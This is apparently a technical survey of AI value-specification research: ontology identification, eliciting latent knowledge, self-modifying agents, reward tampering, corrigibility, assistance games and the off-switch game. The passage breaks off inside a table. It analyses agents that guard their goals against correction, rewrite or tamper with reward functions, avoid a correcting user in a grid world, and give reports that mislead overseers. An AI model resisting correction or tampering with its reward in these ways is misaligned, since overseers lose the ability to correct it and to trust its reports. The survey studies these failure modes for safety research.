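The agent fills the tank. If the programming language made B two bits shorter than A, the agent would drain the tank instead. Its predictions would be just as accurate, so designers who tested only its predictions would not notice the difference.

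The two lamp programs differed on the facts, but A and B represent the same facts about the tank in different forms. A rule that recognized water in either form would therefore assign a full tank the value 10 in both. The designer has to supply that rule before knowing which programs the agent will learn, and some of them may contain nothing that a person would call water. Program C, for instance, only counts the pump's strokes, up for filling and down for draining, and shows the count on the gauge.

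### When better physics removes the atoms

An ontology is the set of basic things from which a model builds its world. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) defines ontology identification as the problem of finding what the designers meant within the agent's current ontology. In his example, programmers want a system to produce diamond. They label possible outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds atoms in the system's first model. After the system learns nuclear physics, the basic objects in its new model are protons, neutrons and electrons, not atoms. The system should recognize that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon atom, but the tool may find no carbon.

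Every outcome in the new model then gets the same score. Suppose the system gives the new model a probability of 0.999999 and the old one 0.000001. A plan that makes a tonne of diamond in the new model but none in the old one has an expected utility of 0. The system would rather take a plan that makes a single gram, and only if indivisible carbon atoms exist after all, because that plan has an expected utility of 0.000001 grams.

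Because the system's predictions have just improved, the first outward sign of trouble might be that it stops making diamonds. The programmers could get an earlier warning by checking how many atoms the tool finds after each change of model. They would easily notice a sudden drop to zero, but might not easily notice a plausible count of the wrong objects.

Soares suggests that the system could keep its labeled examples and reinterpret them whenever it finds a better model. The programmers would then have to supply the examples and a method for inferring what the labels refer to. He thinks formalizing the idea will require new insights, particularly about models that describe the world at several levels at once, since people rarely think about their surroundings in terms of atoms.

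This may not be a separate problem. In a discussion of *A sketch of a value-learning sovereign*, its author mostly agreed that a method that correctly models human mistakes would also handle the mistakes that come from a difference in ontology. The author still worked on ontology identification directly, partly because even easy versions of it seem useful outside value learning.

### Matching a description to the model

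In Hibbard's approach, the designer describes what is valued, and an algorithm searches the learned model for a structure that matches the description. How well this can work depends on what the designer knows about the environment in advance. If the designer knows it completely, as in chess, they can build the model into the agent's program and define the utility function directly in terms of it. If the designer knows nothing about it, no model-based utility function is possible. Hibbard adds that reward does not really cover this case either, because relying on reward already assumes that rewards from the environment will accurately indicate what the agent should do.

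The physical world lies between these extremes. To define a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, the designer might supply his name and address, a physical description and photographs. Hibbard also allows sounds, tables of numbers and mathematical descriptions. He assumes that algorithms exist to match such descriptions to parts of the learned model, and points to research on recognizing people and objects. However, recognition software usually works on images or other sensor data, which the model's internal variables need not resemble.

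For the tank, a designer might write "the stored quantity that rises when the pump fills the tank". In program A, this matches the water level. In B it matches nothing, because the stored quantity is the empty space, which shrinks as the tank fills. In C it matches the count of strokes. Hibbard discusses two ways a description can fail. It may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning until it finds a match, or it may match several things. An algorithm can report both failures, but it cannot report a single wrong match, such as the count in C, because it treats any single match as a success. Hibbard expects agents in the real world to keep learning, so the match may also change later.

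### Carrying utility from an old model to a new one

A designer can avoid descriptions by writing one complete model by hand, assigning a utility to each of its states, and translating those utilities into whatever model the agent adopts later. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to do the translation. De Blanc calls it an ontological crisis when an agent adopts a new model in which its old utility function is no longer well defined.

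His models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and a map $\psi$ in the other direction. Both may spread a state's probability over several others. If the maps are good, each model can simulate the other: translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back gives nearly the same prediction as the new model itself. The procedure therefore minimizes

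$$\sum_x \Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

where $D$ measures how badly the second set of probabilities predicts the first, and is 0 for a perfect match. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes in its sensor terms, so this version follows de Blanc's description in words.) The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states to which $\phi$ sends it.

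De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four locations and then discovers it has five. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A simple search from random starting points found several solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the map in the table. The third column shows de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end. The last column applies the same map to a different utility function.

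| New location | Old location under $\phi$ | Only the right end is worth 1 | Old locations are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The utilities are sensible, although the simulation is rough. An agent that moves right from location 3 always arrives at location 4, but the route through the old model gives location 4 a probability of only 0.36 and location 5 about 0.50. The sum being minimized measures how rough the fit is, so a large value after a change of model would give the designer a reason to distrust the translated utilities.

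In the easier case of the tank, A and B simulate each other perfectly when an empty space of 3 is matched with a water level of 7, and so on for the other values. The agent then fills the tank under either program, because the procedure uses only structure, not labels. For the same reason, the procedure matches the count in C with the water level and treats the count as water. If the designer cares about the water itself, the procedure gives no sign that anything is missing.

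The hidden lamp leads to a different failure. The switch always reverses the lamp and no sensor responds to the lamp, so a map that matches "on" with "on" fits perfectly, but so does one that matches "on" with "off", which reverses the utilities. A designer could discover this ambiguity by comparing the utilities under all the best maps, but would need further information to choose a map.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. The method also requires both models to have the same sensors and actions, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different sizes.

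### Valuing computations

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, object to attaching such a map to each hypothesis about physics, because a hypothesis that includes the map needs only a little more complexity to connect valued things to physics in absurd ways. For example, under such a hypothesis, a constant of nature might double if all the paperclips are red.

One proposal is to make utility depend on which computations the physical universe runs and on their results. The list of possible computations stays the same when the agent changes its theory of physics, so the utility function still applies. To make an agent value diamond, the designer chooses a theory in which diamond is easy to define, such as one with atoms and chemical bonds, and supplies a program that calculates how such a world changes over time. A history that contains diamond counts as real if the universe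 runs the computations that simulate it, even if the agent's best theory of physics contains only quantum fields.

Roughly, the universe runs a computation if something physical depends on the result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7×9. If the universe didn't run this computation, nobody could enter it into a working calculator or work it out mentally, and no 63 objects could ever lie in a 7-by-9 grid. Kosoy and Appel use the name "bridge transform" for the procedure that derives from a hypothesis which computations the universe runs. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a light turns red with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. Whichever the output, the probability of red is at least 0.2 and the probability of not red is at least 0.1. These add up to 0.3, which is the most probability the agent can give to the program not running,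 so the program runs with a probability of at least 0.7.

This only makes sense if the agent is uncertain about the output. With ordinary probability distributions, the transform implies that nearly every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's belief is a set of probability distributions and the agent plans for the worst of them. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that the theory was originally meant to analyze learning when the agent's hypotheses may not include the true environment.

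The approach has a strange consequence called the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. Suppose an agent values experiencing a red room at 1 and a green room at $-1$. The original bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that it is not, because a closer look at the universe might reveal small details that depend on it. In the worst case, the green-room experience is therefore already happening somewhere, and doing nothing is worth $-1$. Creating the red-room experience is worth 0 whether or not the agent also creates the green one, so the agent has no reason to avoid the green room.

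It follows that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, and additional copies of itself can never be bad. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that would create a person and torture them for a hundred years so that a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes that countless copies of this torture already exist unseen, so one more hardly matters, but it does not assume that the ice cream exists. A reply to the post points out that the argument depends on allowing anything to be simulated anywhere.

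Kosoy and Appel admit that people seem to have preferences that violate the principle. They suspect that the practical harm would be small, because much has probably already gone wrong by the time an agent has to choose between destruction and something worse. This argument offers little reassurance to a designer who wants the agent to prevent suffering in ordinary situations.

The 2025 post removes the principle by using a more conservative bridge transform, which lets an agent conclude that a program is not running. In the old version, more precise beliefs never added new possibilities, but in the new version they can. In the post's example, an agent that knows nothing about computation or physics firmly concludes that the two are unconnected. If it then learns the results of the computations, it concludes that the universe runs them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the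 lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has proved that such an agent would learn to act well.

To use this approach now, a designer would need a formal theory of the valued thing, which is plausible for diamond but much harder for people. Kosoy and Appel also do not know how to handle theories that involve chance. If the universe did not run the chosen theory's computations, for instance because the theory is only approximately true, every plan would get the worst-case value and the agent would be indifferent between its plans, much like Soares's system when its tool finds no carbon.

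### Getting the model to report what it contains

Designers who cannot locate the valued thing in a model might train a second system to answer questions about it. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. The system's model may contain the fact that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera. The designers train a reporter to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases where they know the correct answer. The resulting reporter might translate what the model contains, or it might predict what a person watching the camera would believe. As long as people's beliefs in the training cases are correct, both kinds of reporter give the same answers, so the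 training data cannot distinguish them. The designers therefore need something besides these data to make training produce the translator. If training produces the other reporter, the failure is hard to detect, because the camera shows a diamond and the reporter says it is there.

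## Keeping the goal fixed when the agent can change itself

A utility function that picks out the right things in the agent's model is useful only as long as the agent keeps it. A machine with enough control over its surroundings could rewrite its own program, and a more capable machine is more likely to find out how. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate what happens after the replacement, and on whether it foresees that it would then play differently.

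### Three ways to score the future

In this model, every action has two parts, $a_t=(\check a_t,u_{t+1})$. The first part acts on the world, and the second selects the utility function that the agent will have in the next step. Choosing $u_{t+1}=u_t$ leaves the agent unchanged. Each utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to $h_k$, the history up to step $k$ without the edits, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At step $t$, the agent could maximize any of these quantities:

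$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}$ is the expected value if the agent's present policy keeps choosing every action, even after an edit. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}$ is the expected value if each action comes from the policy the agent would have by then. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have after that step, while the other two use the one they have now.

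Suppose the chess agent has two games left, there is no discounting, and its original utility function $u_1$ gives 1 for each win. It wins a game with probability 0.6 if it tries. With a constant utility function, it would have no reason to try and would win with probability 0.05. The agent tries to win the first game and decides during that game whether to replace $u_1$ with the constant function.

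| Agent | Value of keeping $u_1$ | Value of switching to a constant 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $0.6+0.6=1.2$ | $1+1=2$ | switches |
| Ignorant | $0.6+0.6=1.2$ | $0.6+0.6=1.2$ | indifferent |
| Realistic | $0.6+0.6=1.2$ | $0.6+0.05=0.65$ | keeps $u_1$ |

The hedonistic agent scores the first game with the new function, so it has no real reason to play that game well either. The ignorant agent assumes that it will play the second game as seriously as the first, whatever its utility function is by then. If it happens to make the switch, the expected number of wins falls to 0.65, a drop that only the realistic agent predicts.

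Everitt and colleagues prove that the first two results hold generally. Always choosing the constant function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because it yields the highest possible total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma=0.9$. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep that score, and may be hard to stop. For an ignorant agent, no edit changes the value, so the agent may damage itself by accident. Designers who treat the agent as separate from the world, as in AIXI, typically end up with an ignorant agent.

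### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

The theorem for the realistic agent assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function are *modification-independent*, meaning that the probabilities of percepts and the utility of a history depend on what the agent does in the world but not on its edits to itself. The theorem also assumes that the agent's first policy maximizes the realistic value under $u_1$. Under these assumptions, each action the agent takes is as good, judged by $u_1$, as the one its first policy would have chosen, whatever the agent observes and however often it edits itself.

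The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers adopting a policy that would take a suboptimal action after some percept. Every percept has a positive probability in this model, so adopting that policy would lower the expected value, and keeping its initial policy would avoid the loss. The agent therefore does not adopt the new policy, and its next action is also optimal.

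The agent may still make edits that leave its behavior equally good, for example to run faster. Designers therefore don't need to penalize self-modification, and a penalty could also prevent useful edits. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach, so a later version might have bad plans for situations that never arise.

The idea predates the proof: the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, since a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, makes a change only after proving it useful according to its current utility function. Dewey relied on the same principle in 2011 when he remarked that an agent judges future utilities by its current utility function.

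Hibbard then proved a version of it for policies that return both an action and the next policy. He showed that an agent never changes its policy if the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. As Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard establishes only that *some* optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, and the ignorant agent also has such a policy. In the two-game example, one of the ignorant agent's optimal policies keeps $u_1$ and another discards it.

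Under Hibbard's result, the agent can still learn about the world. It cannot recognize a better predictive model by looking ahead with its current one, so it compares models with its past observations. This kind of learning is already part of the framework and requires no self-modification.

These results don't rule out the chess agent altering the program that displays the board, since that changes its percepts and leaves $u_1$ intact. The 2016 theorem also assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what each edit would do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee fails for agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model or discount the future incorrectly. The performance of such agents may deteriorate exponentially. For instance, if each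 edit reduced an agent's performance by 5 percent, about 8 percent would be left after 50 edits. An agent that starts out aligned with human values may also gradually become misaligned.

### Tampering with a reward function or its inputs

A reinforcement learner whose reward comes from a program faces a similar choice. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to corrupt the reward. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the function or influences the feedback that updates it. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets players run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its score directly. In *input tampering*, the function stays intact but receives false information, as with the delusion box.

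Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. Square nodes represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it maximizes, and circles represent all other variables. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

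Let $A_1$ be the agent's first action, $S_2$ the resulting state of the world, $\Theta_2$ the reward function at step 2 and $R_2$ the reward at that step. For a standard reinforcement learner, the diagram contains two paths from the action to this reward:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$$

The designers want the agent to use the first path, which leads through the world. The second path leads through the reward function, so the agent may be able to gain by changing that function. In general, an agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative.

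A design is safe from reward function tampering if its causal diagram has no path from a decision through the reward function to a reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the design is unsafe, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible, and the agent may have nothing to gain from tampering.

### Optimizing the current reward function

To remove the second path, the designer can have the agent evaluate its plans at step $k$ with the reward function it has at that step, $\Theta_k$. The objective changes as follows:

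$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. Since $\Theta_k$ is already in place when the agent chooses its action at step $k$, the action cannot change it.

The agent may still have a different reward function later, and its later actions will then serve a different goal. A *considering* agent, like the realistic agent, takes this into account. It can influence its next action by influencing the reward function that will guide it, so one path through the later function remains, $A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$. An *ignoring* agent, like the ignorant agent, plans as if it would keep optimizing its current function. It has no such path, and so no reason to influence the later function.

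The paper compares these agents in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user on its route, the user corrects the function. The agent can also flip the reward for either object by stepping on a tile. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, the goal area has room for all three, and each object there counts as $+1$ or $-1$.

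| Agent | Objects it collects | Reward it observes | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | both rocks and the diamond | 3 | $-1$ |
| Considering agent | both rocks | 2 | $-2$ |
| Ignoring agent | the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard learner makes both kinds of object valuable and collects everything. The considering agent never uses the tiles, but it walks around the user to keep its mistaken function. It does worst by the designers' standard. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering under the paper's definition, because the designers relied on the agent passing the user. The ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, so it receives the correction when it passes the user.

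The considering agent's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it, if the function has no direct effect on the world, reveals nothing about how the world will change, and scores only states of the world. The ignoring agent has no reason to influence its function at all if the first and third conditions hold. These conditions can fail in practice. For example, if other agents can read the reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A considering agent might also edit its function to learn something from the user's reaction.

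Ordinary learning algorithms may already differ in this respect. Analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite suggest that some variants of SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows, may be naturally considering, while Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on, may be naturally ignoring.

The same problem arises when the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input, as in Hibbard's approach to input tampering. As in the water tank example, a reward function written for one model may reward the opposite behavior under a later model that stores the same facts in another form. A considering agent therefore has a reason to keep its old model, even if the new model predicts better, unless the reward function changes to match the new one.

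### The cost of guarding the goal

An agent that protects its utility function from pointless edits also protects it from useful ones. Suppose the designers of the two-game chess agent want to change its function before the second game so that it plays instructive games with beginners. With the new function, it would win that game with probability 0.1. The realistic agent values the future with the correction at $0.6+0.1=0.7$ and the future without it at 1.2, so it would give up as much as 0.5 expected wins to prevent the correction. It reasons the same way when it refuses the constant function, and this reasoning doesn't depend on whether $u_1$ was a good choice.

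The agent may also remove features that its designers wanted but that do not serve $u_1$. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may edit itself to stop exploring. If the designers intend its utility function to change as it learns what people want, it has a similar reason to stop that learning.

An ignoring agent would accept the correction, since it assigns a value of 1.2 whether or not the correction is made, but it would be just as indifferent to accidental damage to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice of agent depends on whether protection against accidents matters more than the user's ability to make changes. The ignoring agent seems better as long as the designers doubt they have specified the right goal, because they can repair accidental damage more easily than they can overcome a capable agent's resistance.

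More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to construct goals that lead an agent to accept updates. Its standard requires, among other things, that the possibility of an interrupting update, sent through a designated channel, never change which actions are optimal. The standard also covers any agents that the agent might create, since it could otherwise get around the update by building a successor with the old goal.

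The designers also have to avoid making updates too attractive. If they compensate the chess agent for the correction with utility worth 0.5 wins, it becomes indifferent to being corrected. If they give it 0.6, the corrected future is worth 1.3, and the agent will try to get itself corrected. The paper tests for this by capping the value of a future with a changed goal at the value of the same future with the goal preserved, which is 1.2 here. If the cap changes which actions are optimal, the agent had an incentive under its original goal to tamper with that goal.

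### When the agent is part of its environment

The realistic agent can edit itself, but the model still keeps it partly outside its environment, because the environment can neither edit the agent nor respond to the agent's edits to itself. In their work on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter examine how AIXI learns when it also has to explain its own actions. AIXI treats its actions as given and predicts only percepts. Their variant, *joint AIXI*, uses a universal mixture over the sequence of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis has to account for both.

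In joint AIXI, the agent's own actions are evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses had equal weight before the agent's latest action, which had probability 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. After the action, the first hypothesis has three times the weight of the second. In AIXI, the action would leave their weights equal.

This can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a simple environment in which every percept repeats the agent's latest action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. AIXI learns the rule whatever actions it takes, because one of its hypotheses is this environment and predicts every percept correctly.

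The troublesome action sequences are uncomputable, but Wyeth and Hutter cannot rule them out for that reason, because the agent's own actions are also harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses. They therefore assume the worst possible actions, and no one knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

Semimeasure loss contributes to the problem. If the designer rescales the joint mixture so that the probabilities of the next symbol always add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this also holds for random environments is still an open question.

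This uncertainty also affects goal preservation. A realistic agent has to predict how it will act after an edit, and the 2016 theorem assumes that it can. An agent inside its environment would have to learn how to predict this from experience, but joint AIXI is not guaranteed in general to learn even how the world responds to its actions.

Wyeth and Hutter think *reflective AIXI*, developed by researchers at MIRI, is a more promising approach. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about machines that can also consult it. This makes the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so a hypothesis can include the agent's own behavior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the same device for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent can have good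 reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do.

Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, but a real agent may rewrite itself mainly to make better use of limited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter leave open how reflective AIXI would treat repeated self-improvement.

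## Letting the agent learn its utility function from evidence

Dewey proposed the value learner in 2011. Its designers supply a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that assigns each a probability based on the agent's history, so they do not have to commit to one function. The agent can revise its view of what people want without changing its goal, because the pool and the rule stay the same. It therefore lacks the realistic agent's motive to stop such learning.

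### The value learner's formula

Let $h=a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m$ be a complete history. In cycle $k$, a value learner takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)\Big]\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

$U(h)$ is the score that candidate $U$ assigns to the whole history, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right candidate given that history. The bracketed term is the history's average score across the pool, weighted by these probabilities. The universal mixture $\xi$ and the alternating maxima and sums work as they do in AIXI.

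Since the bracketed expression depends only on $h$, it is a utility function over histories, so a value learner is a special case of Dewey's observation-utility maximizer. But its designers need only specify a set of utility functions that contains the right one and a way to recognize it, without knowing in advance which one it is.

$P(U\mid h)$ depends on evidence the agent has yet to collect. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a sandwich-delivery drone that behaves sensibly only if it evaluates each action by the utility function it will have afterwards. This dependence may also give the agent a motive to manipulate the evidence, as Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection*.

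Suppose an assistant has to bring its principal a drink. It assigns probability 2/3 to the candidate "wants coffee" and 1/3 to "wants tea". The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. The table compares Dewey's agent with one that scores every future by its present beliefs.

| Plan | Value to Dewey's agent | Value by present beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee at once | $0.67$ | $0.67$ |
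| Ask, then bring what the principal names | $1-0.1=0.9$ | $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13-0.1\approx0.46$ |

Dewey's agent asks, and would do so as long as asking lowered its utility by less than 1/3. The other agent expects to hear "tea" a third of the time, but even after hearing it, the agent would score a cup of tea at only 1/3, so it has no reason to ask. If the answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected utility of asking is $0.9-\varepsilon$ for Dewey's agent, so it asks as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.23.

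### From actions to preferences

The formula says nothing about which candidates belong in the pool or how evidence should change their probabilities. A designer can derive the evidence rule from Bayes' theorem:

$$P(U\mid \text{behavior})\;\propto\;P(U)\,P(\text{behavior}\mid U)$$

The last factor models how the person would behave if their utility function were $U$, and most of the difficulty is in getting this model right.

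Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined in 2000, uses people's behavior as the evidence. If the model assumes that people never make mistakes, a single cup of tea permanently rules out "wants coffee". A *noisily rational* model instead assumes that people choose action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{U(a)/\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta=1$, someone who wants tea chooses tea 73 percent of the time, and someone who wants coffee chooses tea 27 percent of the time. If the principal makes tea once, the probability of "wants tea" rises from 0.33 to 0.58, and a second cup raises it to 0.79.

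This model assumes that human mistakes are random and independent, but many are systematic. If a man wants to get to work but oversleeps every day, the agent will treat each morning as further evidence that he does not want to go.

Hibbard's proposal relies more on people's judgments than on their actions. He wants the agent to learn human values statistically, much as translation software learns from many examples instead of from linguists' rules. The agent models individual people, predicts how each of them would evaluate a possible future, and combines the results. The man who oversleeps would then probably count as someone who wants to get up. But people can also be wrong about what is good for them, so the designers still have to decide how to weigh what people say against what they do.

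### A person who knows that the agent is learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in plain inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot could adopt its owner's reward function as its own, so that it wants coffee for itself when it learns that its owner wants coffee. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximize the owner's reward. The second is that the method assumes people act as if the robot were not there. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are than to just make the coffee efficiently.

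Their alternative is a two-player game between a human and a robot. In each round, both act and receive the same reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $\theta$ describes the human's preferences. Only the human knows $\theta$, but both know the prior probability of each value. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about $\theta$ and the robot has a reason to learn, although the objective has no explicit term for teaching or learning.

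In their example, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so staples are worth slightly more.

| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
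|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | $2\cdot0.51=1.02$ | 90 staples | $90\cdot0.51=45.9$ | 46.92 |
| One of each | $1$ | 50 of each | $50$ | 51 |

A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that she much prefers staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent. The two choices are equally good when $92(1-\theta)=51$, so in the best joint strategy she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

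In a simulated test of the idea, a human steers a robot across a grid, and the robot then has to find valuable places by itself. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than those that only collected reward. The robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly good but not perfect.

The best joint strategy requires each player to know how the other will interpret their actions. If the robot expects the human to teach, but the human at $\theta=0.49$ simply makes two staples, the robot makes 90 staples and loses 4.1 units of value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human's half of the strategy.

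### Solving larger assistance games

Good strategies are also hard to compute. Two agents with private information generally have to reason about each other's whole history, but in an assistance game the only private information is $\theta$. The robot can therefore base its decisions on the present state and its probabilities for $\theta$, which makes the problem exponentially easier. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cut the computation by another exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Even so, researchers kept to toy problems with about ten possible goals.

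Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for a game based on Minecraft in which a person builds a house and the assistant does not know which of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans the person has in mind. PPO, the standard learning algorithm, failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts rewards and the human's next moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

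In tests with a simulated human and unfamiliar houses, the assistant reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71 to 80 percent. It also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

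This is good evidence that the computation can be manageable with a very large pool, but weaker evidence about the designer's other problems. A goal in this game is just an arrangement of blocks, and the researchers could learn which arrangements were likely from a collection of houses. They also needed an accurate model of how people build.

Two papers from July 2026 show where the computation remains hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an exact solution for problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step, and notes that the general methods are still too slow to use while the robot is acting. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant learn from repeated interaction. In the long run, these algorithms achieve at least $1-1/e$ (about 63 percent) of the best possible value. No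 efficient algorithm can guarantee more in every such game unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### When the agent leaves its off switch alone

Uncertainty about utility can also give an agent a reason to accept being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot deciding whether to take an action whose utility $U_a$ for the human is unknown. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

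A rational human allows the action exactly when $U_a\ge0$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\Pr(U_a>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U_a\mid U_a>0],\;\;\Pr(U_a<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U_a\mid U_a<0]\big\}$$

A robot that waits gains the benefit of good actions it would miss by switching itself off, and avoids the harm of bad actions it would take by acting at once. Neither gain can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

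The result depends heavily on the human's reliability. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) develops an example from Russell in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Suppose that, with probability $\varepsilon$, Alice's answer is the opposite of what she prefers.

| Rob's belief about the utility of booking | Book at once | Ask Alice | Asking is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
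| Uniform from $-40$ to $60$ | $10$ | $18-26\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon<0.31$ |
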